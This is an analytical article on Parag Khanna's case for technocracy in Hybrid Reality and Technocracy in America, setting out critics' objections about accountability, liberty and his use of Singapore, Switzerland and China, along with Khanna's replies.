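# Criticisms of Parag Khanna's case for technocracy and technological optimism, and his replies

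## What Khanna argues and how the books were received

Technocracy is government in which trained administrators, chosen for competence, make or strongly shape policy. Parag Khanna, a writer on geopolitics from India who lives in Singapore, argues that modern states, especially the United States, need more of it. He has a doctorate from the London School of Economics and worked for the World Economic Forum and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, according to Bruno Kaufmann's Swissinfo article *Parag Khanna gives his prescription for democracy*.

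Parag Khanna makes his case in two books. *Hybrid Reality* (2012), a short e-book he wrote with Ayesha Khanna for the TED conference's publishing arm, deals with technology and the power of states. *Technocracy in America* (2017) sets out a plan for rebuilding the US federal government.

### The Hybrid Age

The Khannas took their model from Alvin and Heidi Toffler, the American futurists behind *Future Shock* (1970), who divided history into an agrarian, an industrial and an informational wave. The Khannas add a fourth era, the Hybrid Age, in which humans and technology evolve together. In the abstract of a lecture they gave that spring, Oxford Martin School's *Hybrid reality* (2012), they write that this era is distinct because technologies are rapidly combining with one another and people are becoming more closely integrated with technology.

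Parag Khanna wrote further about how technologies are combining in a WIRED UK essay, *So Long, Information Age. Hello, Hybrid Age*. He argued that people who speak of an "Information Age" treat information technology as if it were all of technology, while physics, biology, mathematics and neuroscience are merging. Technology's integration with people is partly physical, through devices and treatments that enter the body, and partly psychological. The Khannas expect the Hybrid Age to last until the Singularity, when machines surpass human intelligence. They report the inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate for this as 2040, but his own book on the subject says 2045.

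The Khannas argue that how well a society fares in this era depends on its *Technik*, a German word they use for its capacity to master technology and put it to good use. In *Welcome to the Hybrid Age*, Khanna described Technik to Honan as the values and skills that let people integrate technologies successfully. A country has good Technik if it has prepared its population for the economy through education and training, as does an oil company that invests in green technology. The measure for individuals is the "technology quotient", or TQ, which covers the ability to use new devices and, above all, to adapt to them.

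The Khannas argue that whoever masters the leading technologies of an era will lead its economy and dominate its geopolitics. They therefore conclude in *Hybrid Reality* that a "balance of innovation" has replaced the military balance of power as the measure of what a nation can do. The future may be a worldwide class struggle over technology or a "Pax Technologica" of openness and broad access, they write, depending on how widely TQ spreads. Their claim about leadership comes close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and drives social change, though they write that Technik also includes a concern for technology's effects on people.

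The Khannas apply these ideas to forms of government in a passage that the technology critic Evgeny Morozov quotes, with cuts, in *The Naked and the TED*, his review of the book for The New Republic. They write that citizens who deliberate, give feedback and receive services through technology may take part in government more truly than citizens who occasionally vote for a representative. They argue that democracy needs crowds to take part but cannot guarantee that the crowds are wise. They cite Argentina, Hungary and Thailand as examples of "futile populism" and call such states "prime candidates to be superseded by better-designed technocracies", which they think would probably do more for their citizens. They add that the lesson for Western democracies from China is "technocrats with term limits".

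The passage makes the modest, narrow claim that a well-run technocracy would serve people better than a democracy that has already broken down. It also makes a much bolder and broader claim, that consulting people through technology may be truer participation than an election. That claim would apply to Sweden as much as to Thailand. Five years later Khanna extended the argument to the United States, which had not been on the list of failures.

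### The argument of *Technocracy in America*

Between the two books, Khanna began calling the kind of state he had in mind an "info-state", one that plans and governs by data and expert judgement. In his account, the data include statistics about citizens, but officials also constantly watch the world economy and world politics, build scenarios, and steer industry and the workforce accordingly. He told Weingarten, in *Globalization*, that the info-state is "a technocracy with feedback loops". Its officials use surveys and elections to learn how they are doing.

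Khanna first drafted the American book as a section of *Connectography* (2016), his study of infrastructure and global networks, and published it separately on 10 January 2017, ten days before Donald Trump's inauguration. In a newspaper column republished by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2017), he wrote that he had to change only a few sentences after Trump's victory, because a political system's health depends on its institutions and not on personalities.

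Khanna's argument starts from the claim that democracy is a means to a higher objective, good governance. The philosopher Yevhen Laniuk, one of his sharpest critics, quotes him on this in *Utopia Revived* (2020). Khanna writes that ordinary people do not measure their lives by how democratic their state is, but by whether they are safe in their city, can afford a home, have steady work and a plan for old age, and can stay close to friends and family. In his view, the capacity to meet such needs separates successful countries from failing ones, whether they are rich or poor, left or right, democratic or authoritarian.

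Khanna puts the same thought in terms of legitimacy, a government's right to rule. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' part in choosing and controlling the government, while output legitimacy comes from the results it delivers. In a statement for GDI, a Swiss research institute, Khanna wrote that "Elections are an instrument of accountability, not a mode of delivery," and that no amount of input legitimacy can make up for a failure to deliver the basics. But he also told Geopolitical Monitor that good technocracies draw their legitimacy both from how citizens select the government and from what they want from it, including clean water, reliable transport, good schools and freedom of expression. In later work he turned the idea into a measure of how well a state functions, which he called "stateness", based on factors such as public services, infrastructure and government efficiency.

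Khanna cites the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion poll, as evidence that the public is ready for this. The share of Americans who want experts to decide what is best for the country rose from 32 to 49 per cent. By his account, the share of Europeans and Americans who find it essential to live in a democracy has fallen from two-thirds to under one-third since the Second World War. The survey only began in 1981, so the second comparison is actually between older and younger respondents. Wanting experts to decide also does not mean wanting fewer elections, and Khanna himself thinks Americans want a balance of the two.

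Khanna says the United States suffers from "an abundance of representation and a deficit of administration". He argues that members of Congress have too much power, governors and mayors have too little, and too many officials have trained in law rather than policy. In his account, politicians have cut the civil service and congressional staff since the Reagan years, and outside contractors with less experience have taken over work at higher cost. Every change of president also removes thousands of senior officials at once. He sees the result in America's falling international rankings for life expectancy, education and public safety.

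His remedy is direct technocracy, which combines rule by expert committees with frequent consultation of citizens through votes, surveys and data. He takes the consultation from Switzerland, where citizens vote on individual policies, and the administration from Singapore, where a highly trained civil service plans decades ahead. Khanna presents this as a middle path between democratic populism and technocratic authoritarianism. He wrote in the column that populism can be reckless with money and socially divisive, and that technocratic authoritarianism can be "counter-productive, tone-deaf and provoke public resentment". Officials would use data to learn what people want without the distortions of lobbies and middlemen and, in a phrase that Laniuk quotes, "to balance what people want with what is good for them".

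Khanna argues that American voters in 2016 rejected an elite, not rule by experts. He defines a technocrat as a career professional who knows how to run a large bureaucracy, who rose by merit (in Singapore, through a hard civil service examination and long service), and whose only job is to improve citizens' welfare. A good degree and good connections are not enough. This definition excludes Hillary Clinton's circle and Barack Obama, who in Khanna's view had managed nothing before he ran the federal government. Khanna says he is very suspicious of "opinionated elites". An experienced governor comes close to his definition, which explains much about the institutions he proposes.

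### The reforms, and what remains elected

Khanna set out the plan in the book and again in several interviews and essays, and the details shift a little between them. In outline it looks like this:

| Institution | Khanna's proposal | How members get their posts |
|---|---|---|
| Presidency | A collective presidency of about seven people who decide jointly | Voters still elect the president; the others are a mix of elected politicians and appointees |
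| House of Representatives | A multi-party parliament that consults citizens continuously through data | Election |
| Senate | Abolished in favour of an Assembly of Governors, two from each state | Election |
| Supreme Court | Ten-year terms, and a power to propose constitutional amendments | Appointment, after nomination by a committee of judicial experts |
| Civil service | More money, better pay, longer careers, less control by political appointees | Appointment on merit |

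Khanna explains the collective presidency most fully in the Quartz essay *Seven presidents are better than one*. He argues that no single person can now keep track of everything a president must decide, and that Switzerland, Singapore and China are all led by small groups whose members share responsibility for the whole. In the American version, an executive committee within the cabinet would consist of the president, the vice president and five to seven others, who would hold such departments as defence, treasury, justice and infrastructure. Sitting elected officials, such as senior members of Congress and governors, would make up about half of the full cabinet, experienced civil servants a quarter, and people personally invited by the president the remaining quarter. Khanna would also merge departments, for instance Transportation with Housing and Urban Development, or Education with Labor.

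Khanna believes a president could do much of this without a constitutional amendment, since the Constitution does not mention the cabinet. It bars sitting members of Congress from holding executive office, so he has them serve as auxiliary or rotating members who advise. But advisers cannot outvote a president, so without an amendment the collective presidency would last only as long as the president agreed to be bound by it.

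The Assembly of Governors reflects a similar preference for people with executive experience. Khanna points out that more than half of all senators used to sit in the House, so the second chamber largely repeats the first. Governors manage budgets and bureaucracies, and in his experience they get along. Each state would elect two, either on a joint ticket or by taking the two most popular candidates. One would work in the state capital and the other in Washington. In The Cipher Brief's interview *Fix What is Broken*, Khanna admits that this is among his more controversial ideas. He prefers a multi-party parliament because he thinks several parties hold each other to account better than two do. He wants the court to have fresh ideas, less partisan nominations, and judges who pursue constitutional reform instead of waiting for cases.

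Under Khanna's plan, voters would still choose the president, the parliament and the governors, and he has denied wanting to abolish democracy. He told Kaufmann that he wants democracies to become stronger, with more direct rights for citizens on the Swiss model. The headline of Ana Swanson's Washington Post article about the book, *The U.S. Might Be Better Off Without Congress — And A President*, makes the plan sound much more drastic than it is.

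Even so, elections would decide less than they do now. Khanna told The Cipher Brief that expert committees would use "electoral feedback", surveys and data to determine which policies serve society's long-term interest, so votes would be one source of information among several. The Congressional Research Service's unelected analysts now answer questions from members of Congress. Khanna would also have them prepare legislation and narrow Congress's choices to those that benefit the most citizens. Swiss referendums are half of his inspiration, but the list of American reforms he gave Geopolitical Monitor has no binding national referendum, only "real-time citizen consultation", which officials could disregard.

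Khanna said at the time that almost none of the structural reforms would happen under Trump. He hoped instead that the United States would borrow policies on infrastructure or health care from abroad. He calls foreign systems a menu from which Americans can pick single dishes.

### Reception

The best-known admirers of *Hybrid Reality* appear as endorsers on Parag Khanna's own website. The Tofflers called the book a "visionary synthesis", and Peter Diamandis, chairman of Singularity University, where Ayesha Khanna was a faculty adviser, also praised it. In his review, Morozov argued that the book was empty as an account of technology and authoritarian in its politics, and he called Parag Khanna "an intellectual impostor".

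The New Republic, which published the review, had been hostile to Khanna for some time. In 2011 its editors put him on a list of over-rated thinkers because of an earlier book on diplomacy, *How to Run the World*, calling it a "self-congratulatory anthology of clichés and platitudes". Salon's *The New Republic's hack list equal parts fun and annoying* (2011) quoted the entry and added its own insult, "TED conman". A New Republic column, *What's Wrong With Microsoft, Google, Davos, and New America Foundation*, had mocked the same book as a parody. Some of the harshness in Morozov's review was therefore typical of the magazine, but his detailed arguments against the Khannas' idea of technology do not depend on his tone.

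Responses to *Technocracy in America* were more divided. The Kirkus Reviews critic found it "refreshingly original" and a stimulus to debate, but complained that Khanna's judgements were sometimes peremptory and that he omitted the classic case for a single president. Khanna reprints the whole review on his website. The economist Tyler Cowen does not agree with everything in the book, but calls it one of the most important rethinkings of what has gone wrong in the United States. Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School thought the argument bold, crazy and "essentially" correct. He agreed completely with the diagnosis and its urgency, and asked readers to set aside the sensible judgement that the cure was politically impossible.

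Swiss readers, whose country is half of Khanna's model, were less enthusiastic. Adrienne Fichter, in Swissinfo's *A critic who misunderstands Swiss democracy*, accused Khanna of making factual errors and of really admiring Singapore while professing to admire Switzerland. Kaufmann, who interviewed him in Singapore for Swissinfo, was friendlier but doubted that the ideas would work elsewhere as easily as Khanna supposed. Laniuk, writing from Lviv in Ukraine, found the book exciting to read but rejected nearly all of it. He compared it to Thomas More's *Utopia*, as a plan for a well-ordered society that would deprive its citizens of liberty.

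## Who would hold the technocrats to account

Experts make mistakes and officials abuse their positions, so any system of government needs a way to correct or remove them. Democracies mainly use elections. Khanna would move a good deal of power from elected politicians to career officials, whom voters cannot dismiss. His critics argue that he never explains what would hold those officials to account in place of elections.

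### Laniuk on liberty and utopia

Laniuk, who makes the argument at greatest length, places *Technocracy in America* in an old dispute between two views of society. In the liberal view, which he traces to Pericles' praise of Athens, a society exists so that its members can be free. In the utopian view, which he traces to Plato, it exists to achieve some greater good, and rulers may limit freedom to achieve it. He borrows the mathematical psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre's distinction between ethical systems that ban evil and those that promote good. A government that promotes good may harm some people if enough good comes of it, while one that follows a ban on evil may not violate people's rights for the sake of an economic goal. Laniuk puts Khanna among the promoters of good, because Khanna treats democracy as a means and good governance as the end.

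The two views disagree about who should speak on public affairs. The Athenians had a word, *isegoria*, for the equal right of all citizens to take part in political debate. Laniuk illustrates it with a passage from Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates observes that the Athenian assembly calls in builders to advise on buildings and shipwrights to advise on ships, but lets any carpenter, cobbler or sailor speak on affairs of state. Socrates supposes that the Athenians do this because they think political wisdom can't be taught. Laniuk's own reason for letting everyone speak is that a republic is a "common cause" of free people, so taking part in it is itself an exercise of liberty. If he is right, an expert who decides on the citizens' behalf, even wisely, deprives them of some of that liberty.

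Utopian thinkers suppose that the public good exists independently of what people want and that a wise ruler can discover it. Laniuk cites the political theorists Christopher Bickerton and Carlo Accetti against this view. They argue that the decisions of a party democracy are legitimate because they come from procedures that express freedom and equality, not because they approach a truth that existed before politics. In Laniuk's view, Khanna gives data the place that Plato gave to philosophical knowledge, so officials who can read the public good from data have no need to ask for consent.

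This argument fits technical questions, such as whether a bridge will stand, which a vote cannot settle. It fits less well when the decision depends on what citizens value, such as whether to spend money on a bridge or on pensions, because engineers have no special authority on that question. Khanna's remark that data help "to balance what people want with what is good for them" covers both kinds of decision and leaves the balancing to officials.

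Laniuk then draws six parallels with *Utopia*, More's account of an imaginary island:

- A wise founder shapes the state. More has King Utopus, and Khanna has Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, whom he calls the inspiration of today's state-builders in place of Thomas Jefferson.
- The rulers know what is good for the citizens, who approve of whatever the rulers do, like bees in a hive.
- The ideal has a model in real life. Laniuk thinks More had monasteries in mind, while Khanna points to foreign governments.
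- Happiness is the guiding aim.
- The state can always see its citizens. More's island has no taverns or other places for private meetings, and Khanna's officials collect data from social media.
- The author writes in a time of upheaval, More at the start of capitalism and Khanna in the digital economy.

Some of these parallels would fit almost any reformer. A campaigner for a national health service, for example, also points to happier people abroad. The parallel about happiness is more damaging. Laniuk notes that the Soviet Union had many of the things on Khanna's list of what ordinary people want, such as safe cities, affordable homes and provision for old age. It lacked liberty, and judging a government only by what it delivers would not reveal that. Khanna has a partial defence, since he told Geopolitical Monitor that citizens want freedom of expression from a government. But he listed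 it alongside dependable childcare and ease of doing business, and he gives no rule for cases where freedom conflicts with the other items.

In More's *Utopia*, as Laniuk describes it, households elect officials, and the higher officials choose a king for life. Laniuk leaves out that the Utopians may remove the ruler if they suspect him of planning to enslave them. But More also makes it a capital crime to discuss affairs of state outside the senate and the popular assembly, so the Utopians have no *isegoria*. Khanna proposes no such ban on speech.

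Laniuk's practical objection is that Khanna never asks three questions. How should society react when a technocratic government begins to abuse its power? How can society take power back after discarding its democratic institutions as "an unnecessary ballast"? What, apart from their own virtue, would keep the technocrats honest? Laniuk writes that democracy may be less efficient, but it has answers to these questions.

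The question about taking power back overstates what Khanna proposes. His plan keeps the main elections, which Laniuk does not take into account when he writes that Khanna would reject the people's sovereignty altogether. Khanna is partly responsible for this reading, because in passages that Laniuk quotes, he calls direct technocracy "superior to representative democracy" and writes that China's rise has shown that delivery without democracy is better than too much democracy without delivery.

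The questions about abuse and honesty are harder to dismiss. Voters can punish politicians at elections, but not the career officials to whom Khanna would give more power. His safeguards are examinations, long service and good pay, which may produce able and honest officials but do not help once a bad one has risen through the system.

### Procedure, participation and populism

Fichter, the Swissinfo critic, objects to treating democracy as a means to an end. She writes that it is primarily "an open and unbiased procedure" and that its legitimacy depends on the engagement of the people its decisions affect. She grants that the Swiss hoped for more prosperity when they introduced the popular initiative, which lets citizens force a vote on their own proposal, but she considers that aim secondary. A Swiss vote also produces a binding yes or no, whereas officials who gather opinions from surveys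 and online comments must interpret those opinions themselves.

Khanna could accept much of this and still reply that people will abandon a fair procedure if it never gives them decent schools or safe streets. Fichter goes too far in saying that democracy is never primarily a means to efficient government, since many people value elections because they remove governments that fail. But citizens disagree about which results matter most, and a vote can settle that disagreement in a way that good results cannot.

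Laniuk also draws on Sheri Berman, a political scientist at Barnard College who disputes the broader view that too much popular rule endangers liberal rights. In *The Pipe Dream of Undemocratic Liberalism*, Berman (2017) discusses the journalist Fareed Zakaria's warning, almost twenty years earlier, about "illiberal democracy", in which free elections exist without the rule of law. Berman accepts that majorities can become tyrannical, but she argues that liberalism without democratic checks can just as easily decay into oligarchy. She adds that illiberal democracy has most often been a stage on the way to liberal democracy. She also wrote in an essay for the magazine Dissent, excerpted in Democracy Digest's *‘Hyperdemocratization’ not to blame for western democracies’ ills*, that it is a mistake to blame populism on an excess of democracy.

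Berman's explanation of populism is nearly the reverse of Khanna's. In her Dissent essay, she argues that Western political institutions have decayed, or have handed responsibility to unelected supranational bodies, and can no longer turn many citizens' demands into action. Berman (2018), in *Populism Is a Problem. Elitist Technocrats Aren't the Solution*, also mentions economic problems, changing social norms and rising immigration. Her remedy is for citizens to participate more and for elites to be more responsive.

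The disagreement is clearest over the European Union. According to Fichter, Khanna thinks the EU's technocrats have too little power to impose the measures that would strengthen Europe. Berman thinks that giving power to technocratic bodies helped cause Europe's troubles. Laniuk agrees with her and argues that giving them more power cannot solve those troubles.

That conclusion follows only if technocracy is a main cause of populism, and Berman names several others. Participation does not guarantee a cure either, since the Swiss vote on policies several times a year and their largest party, the Swiss People's Party, is populist. Berman and Khanna also agree more than Laniuk allows, as both think that institutions have decayed and that governments should respond better to citizens. But Berman wants citizens to judge whether a government has responded, while Khanna leaves much of that judgement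 to officials who study the feedback.

### Hamilton's case for a single president

Khanna wrote both in Quartz and in the book that "Seven heads are better than one, period." The Kirkus Reviews critic objected that he had not dealt with Alexander Hamilton's arguments for a single executive. Hamilton made them in *Federalist* No. 70 (1788), one of a series of essays written to persuade New York to ratify the Constitution. RAND's *Oval Office Overhaul* (2007) quotes the essay's best-known line, that "energy in the executive is a leading character in the definition of good government."

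Hamilton thought that one person could act faster than a committee, above all in war. His argument about accountability bears more closely on Khanna. When several people share executive power, each can blame the others for a failure, and the public cannot tell whom to punish. Hamilton wrote that a plural executive tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility". He also argued that a single president is easier to watch.

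Khanna's Quartz essay contains a reply of sorts, though it does not mention Hamilton. He writes that the members of a collective executive are all accountable for the success of the whole system. He argues that Donald Trump would have to win over half a dozen colleagues, nearly all with more experience of government, before he could act on a whim. This is a sensible answer to the danger of rash decisions, but it does not answer Hamilton's point about blame, because Hamilton thought shared responsibility would protect the guilty.

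Switzerland has had a collective executive since 1848, so the arrangement can work. Khanna notes that a coalition of the same four parties has dominated the Swiss council for over fifty years. Swiss voters therefore seldom replace the government, but they can reject its laws in a referendum. Khanna proposes a similar council for the United States but does not make clear whether binding referendums would come with it. He also suggests that a president might serve a single term of six or eight years to concentrate on policy, but voters would then be unable to vote that president out.

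### Khanna's answers

In 2017, The Cipher Brief asked Khanna how he would stop a technocratic elite from becoming a corrupt oligarchy. He replied that democracy is no guarantee against tyranny, since people were then worried that democracy was producing it. He cited Plato's warning that democracy ends in tyranny unless "guardians" moderate it, and said that "guardians" was the ancient word for technocrats. He added that they would not be leaders for life and "may themselves be democratically elected".

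Khanna is right that elections alone do not prevent tyranny, and his critics can accept this. But he answered the interviewer's question about the experts by talking about the voters. To show that guardians make tyranny less likely, he would have to explain what stops the guardians from becoming tyrants. Plato proposed forbidding them private property, whereas Khanna would pay his officials well and says that they may be elected. If they are elected, the safeguard is still elections; otherwise, the interviewer's question remains unanswered.

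Khanna has better answers elsewhere. In HuffPost's *Sick Of American Democracy*, he favors a multi-party parliament, where coalition governments must keep their promises or risk a snap election that could remove them within ninety days. He also wants the winner of the popular vote to become president, and he expects more parties to mean fewer safe seats. In a passage of the book quoted in a 2018 review on the blog Esoteric Revue, he argues that "distributing authority is as powerful a check on tyranny as democracy", by which he means moving power to states and cities. These measures could well make American government more accountable. But none of them depends on giving experts more power, and most work because voters and parties can remove people from office.

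Khanna was less convincing when Geopolitical Monitor asked him about Americans who value their system because its complexity keeps any one branch or party from dominating. He answered that old principles may no longer be relevant, and that the Electoral College and the two-party system are neither democratic nor virtuous. But someone can oppose both and still want Congress and the courts to restrain the president.

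"I am not for the abolition of democracy," Khanna told Kaufmann in the Swissinfo interview. He said that his publisher had chosen the titles of his books, which could mislead. He argued that without a say between elections, citizens have only "representative governance". In *To save America, break up the presidency*, an interview for Fast Company, Landy likewise presents the reforms as a way to strengthen American democracy.

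In the same conversation with Kaufmann, though, Khanna said he would rather see the same parties govern for many years and talk with citizens every day, as he believes they do in Singapore and Switzerland. That preference is hard to reconcile with his praise for governments that can fall in ninety days. Politicians who expect to stay in office whatever happens can listen to citizens daily and still ignore them. Kaufmann says participation in Singapore is only consultative and depends on the goodwill of the ruling family.

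### How a bad policy might end

To see how much control would remain, suppose that a committee of health experts recommends closing small rural hospitals and concentrating care in regional centres. Costs fall and average survival improves, but in remote counties more people die on the way to hospital. The policy benefits the greatest number of citizens, which is the standard Khanna sets for the options that expert staff would put before Congress.

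The officials themselves might notice the deaths if their figures are broken down by county. They would then have to admit their own error while surveys showed that most of the country was content.

Under the collective presidency, a president who wanted to reopen the hospitals would need to persuade the executive committee, which Khanna calls the "central decision-making body". But without a constitutional amendment the committee could only advise, so voters could still seek to reopen the hospitals by electing a president willing to overrule it.

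Parliament would have more direct ways to hold the technocrats to account. The blog review describes a version of the plan in which parliament chooses the executive from among its own members and elections have no fixed date, so a majority could bring the government down. In HuffPost, Khanna imagined a directly elected president working alongside a prime minister, which would make it less clear whom to blame. In either version, members could also pass a law to reopen the hospitals. But the staff who prepare legislation would already have narrowed the choices, and a bill that helps a minority at the majority's expense might not be among them. Khanna does not say whether members could introduce such a bill anyway.

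The rural counties would probably have their best chance in the Assembly of Governors, where a thinly populated state has as many seats as California. Governors could also keep hospitals open with state money. The Supreme Court could help only by ruling the closures unconstitutional or by proposing an amendment. The blog reviewer understood public referendums to be a check on the whole system, but even a binding referendum might fail, since campaigners would be asking most voters to give up a benefit.

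At the next election, voters could dismiss the politicians who had backed the closures, but the civil servants who designed them would stay. Khanna sees this continuity as an advantage, and writes in HuffPost that such officials could carry out long-term plans "even when elected officials do nothing". In practice, the closures would continue until somebody assembled a majority to stop them.

So citizens could get the policy reversed, contrary to what Laniuk's questions imply, but they would have few ways to hold the people responsible for it to account. Permanent officials can be compatible with democracy, as in Britain, where ministers can overrule them. Khanna could remove much of the objection by stating that elected politicians may always overrule the experts and who may dismiss an official who hides a failure, but this would mean giving up some of the protection from politics that he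 wants for his technocrats.

### The "technocratic republican empire"

Khanna came somewhat closer to such a rule in 2025, in a talk that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *The Stability of Nations and the Next World Order*. He said that Americans were redesigning their state and should think about what kind they wanted. He suggested a "technocratic republican empire", using "empire" to mean the position the United States already holds in the world, and conceded that technocracy "doesn't actually have a very positive reputation at the moment". The phrase omits the word "democratic", though he told the audience that he did not want the country to lose any more of its democratic characteristics.

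He said he was writing an essay on the idea, but he does not appear to have published it under that name. *Technocratic Deliberation and Asian Peace* (2025), which his website listed that July, proposes a framework for peace in Asia.

Near the end of the talk, Khanna described what he calls parastatal organisations, public bodies that work at a distance from party politics, as a central bank does. He thought they could run infrastructure, health care or a sovereign wealth fund (a state's investment fund). His model was the many sovereign wealth funds that have independent managers and answer to a parliament. Such bodies would be more clearly accountable than Plato's guardians, because each has a limited task and legislators can question the people who run it. This arrangement suits an investment fund better than a health service, where, as with the rural hospitals, the hard choices are about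 whose needs come first.

Khanna then said that a president could create such a body, with a ten-year vision, without a mandate from Congress. A body created this way would lack the parliamentary oversight that makes the model attractive. It might not be much more independent either, because ten years is longer than two presidential terms and a successor could abolish it by executive order.

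## Whether Singapore, China and Switzerland support the case

Khanna relies heavily on the examples of Singapore, Switzerland and China. His model, direct technocracy, combines Singapore's trained officials with Switzerland's constant consultation of citizens, and he takes China's rise as proof that a government can deliver results without democracy. His critics doubt that he describes these countries fairly and that the examples prove his case.

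### Asia's turn to technocrats

In an essay for the South China Morning Post, Khanna (2017) wrote that Asian governments were working on infrastructure, education and jobs while Western democracies were "creaking". He called technocracy a more important feature of Asia's future than democracy. He argued that citizens of India, Indonesia and the Philippines were tired of living in lively societies with dysfunctional governments, so they had all elected leaders who promised competent management. In Project Syndicate's *Can the East Save the West?*, Khanna (2019) added that Asian models of government were spreading faster than Western ones.

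The 2017 essay presented Singapore, China, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand as the better-run countries. Khanna admitted that Malaysia was deeply corrupt, that Vietnam had only one party and that generals had overthrown Thailand's elected government in 2014. He still thought these states had performed better since colonial rule than large democracies such as Bangladesh. But Thailand was never a colony, and Bangladesh was one of the world's poorest countries when it became independent in 1971. A comparison with South Korea and Taiwan, which began moving to democracy in the late 1980s and are far richer than Thailand or Vietnam, would have supported his case less well.

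His examples could support the claim that a country does better with a capable civil service, which few of his critics dispute, or the claim that it loses little by being less democratic. Khanna moves easily between the two. In finews.asia's *Parag Khanna*, an interview from early 2025, he was asked whether Singapore's political autocracy troubled him. "No, it's a great virtue," he replied. He added that Switzerland works because of its professional civil servants, not its democracy, and that Singapore is more democratic than people assume because its government constantly consults the public.

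The claim about Switzerland is hard to test, because the Swiss have had both good officials and direct democracy for well over a century. The two also affect each other. Any 50,000 citizens can force a referendum on a new federal law, so officials consult parties, cantons and interest groups before parliament votes. Some of the competence Khanna admires may therefore come from direct democracy, which he gives less credit.

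### What the praise leaves out

Morozov, in The New Republic, objected that the Khannas praised Singapore as "seamlessly efficient" without explaining how it became so. He quoted Lee Kuan Yew, the country's first prime minister, as saying that whenever anyone started something that might unravel Singapore's orderly society, "I put a stop to it without hesitation." Lee's governments detained opponents without trial, and he and his colleagues won defamation suits that bankrupted some of their critics.

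Laniuk makes the same complaint about *Technocracy in America*. He says it praises the economies of Singapore and China at length but doesn't mention Singapore's restrictions on the opposition or Chinese totalitarianism. He considers the success and the repression inseparable. But if growth did require repression, Khanna could use that to justify the repression. Growth doesn't seem to require it, since South Korea and Taiwan kept growing after their dictatorships ended. Laniuk would have a stronger argument if he said that a state judged by its results should be judged by all of them, including the people it imprisons.

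Khanna's praise for China is harder to defend. The Khannas predicted that people would come to see China's 12th Five-Year Plan, which promised $1.5 trillion for favoured industries, as the seminal document of the early 21st century. Morozov noted that they never mention Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto in which Chinese citizens called for constitutional government and human rights. A Chinese court sentenced Liu Xiaobo, one of its main drafters, to eleven years in prison.

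Morozov also found it "outright offensive" to imply that China's technocrats had term limits. He was not entirely right in 2012, because the constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms, and Hu Jintao gave up the party leadership that autumn. But only custom limited how long someone could lead the party, which is the more powerful post. In 2018 China's legislature removed the limit on the presidency, and Xi Jinping began a third term in 2023. China's rulers could therefore abolish, when they chose, a safeguard that the Khannas had recommended to Western democracies.

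According to Fichter's critique for Swissinfo, Khanna also argues that the Chinese authorities show they take complaints about pollution or corruption seriously when they censor social media and punish users. She calls this a euphemism for a police state. Punishing users also leaves officials knowing less about what is wrong, because people who expect punishment will stop complaining.

Fichter found a factual error in what Khanna wrote about Switzerland. Khanna claimed that the Swiss trust direct democracy so much that they find their parliament irritating, and that somebody had recently launched a popular initiative to abolish it. René Lenzin of the Federal Chancellery, which handles such initiatives, told Swissinfo that no such initiative existed. Fichter suspects that Khanna had confused it with a plan to fill the lower house by drawing lots, which would have kept the parliament. She adds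 that, according to surveys, the Swiss have great confidence in parliament. The mistake is small, but it made Swiss voters appear to support Khanna's argument against elected representatives.

Khanna has since become more critical of China. In a later essay for the public relations firm Edelman, he conceded that China had cracked down on even minimal free expression and that India's government was undermining secularism.

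### Singapore's ratings and its voters

When Kaufmann pointed out in his Swissinfo interview that Singapore does badly in rankings of democracy and freedom, Khanna answered that the rankings "use antiquated methods" and give too much weight to elections. He said Singapore is stable and successful because its leaders constantly adapt to citizens' preferences.

This reply does not apply to Freedom House, the American organisation that publishes the best-known ranking of freedom. It awards up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, such as a free press and fair courts, so elections make up well under half of the score. In its 2025 report, Switzerland scored 96, the United States 84, Singapore 48 and China 9. Singapore lost about half the available points in each category. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, classed Singapore in 2025 as an electoral autocracy, meaning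 that it holds multi-party elections but they are not free and fair enough to make it a democracy.

Khanna is right that a score for freedom does not measure how well a government works. The World Bank measures the two separately. Its paper *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025) describes six dimensions, including "government effectiveness" and "voice and accountability", which the Bank builds from 35 sources of surveys and expert opinion. Singapore has for years ranked at or near the top of the world for effectiveness but only around the middle for voice and accountability. China ranks above the middle for effectiveness and close to the bottom for voice and accountability. The United States does well on both, and Switzerland does better still. A government can therefore be highly effective without being very accountable, as in Singapore, but Switzerland shows that the two can be combined.

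Singapore's general election of May 2025 gives some support to Khanna's claim about citizens' preferences. The People's Action Party, which has governed since 1959, won 65.6 per cent of the vote and 87 of the 97 seats. The opposition competes on unequal terms, but the government does not falsify the results, and most voters wanted the party to stay in power.

But the party's history suggests that elections, more than digital consultation, make its leaders adapt. In 2011 its share of the vote fell to 60 per cent, then its worst result since independence, partly because voters were angry about immigration and the cost of housing. The government responded by tightening the rules for foreign workers and building more public housing, and in 2015 the party recovered to almost 70 per cent. In Keen On America's *Parag Khanna on the Countries Best Positioned to Win the 21st Century*, Khanna cites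 Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as non-democratic states that have managed high immigration while democracies struggled with it politically, but Singapore struggled with it politically too.

Khanna also answers complaints about civil liberties by saying that Asian societies weigh rights differently. Asked about human rights at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025, he said that each society would increasingly define its own values, and that Asian conceptions of rights include economic rights and benefits to the community as much as civil rights. In McKinsey's *What makes Asia ‘Asian’?*, he lists social conservatism among what he calls the new Asian values and says it helps explain why some governments are cautious about free speech. He told Edelman's readers that social conservatism should not excuse media censorship or discrimination against minorities.

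Outsiders can learn how a society ranks things like housing and newspapers only if its members are free to argue about them. People may well care more about housing, but a government that restricts the argument cannot cite their silence as agreement. South Korea and Taiwan had fast-growing economies in the 1980s, and large numbers of their citizens still protested for the right to choose their rulers.

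### Whether a small state can teach a large one

Singapore is a single city of about six million people, and Switzerland has about nine million. The Cipher Brief suggested to Khanna in 2017 that what works there might not work in a country as large and diverse as the United States. He replied that Americans could choose from his menu of foreign systems without adopting the whole Swiss, German or Chinese model.

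A state can copy a self-contained policy, such as a method of training nurses or financing railways, without copying anything else. Copying works less well for political institutions, which often depend on one another. Singapore's officials can plan decades ahead partly because they expect the same party to be in power, and the Swiss can tolerate a government that hardly ever changes partly because they can overturn its laws. An American reformer who copied Singapore's long-term planning and Switzerland's collective executive might not reproduce the conditions that make each of them work.

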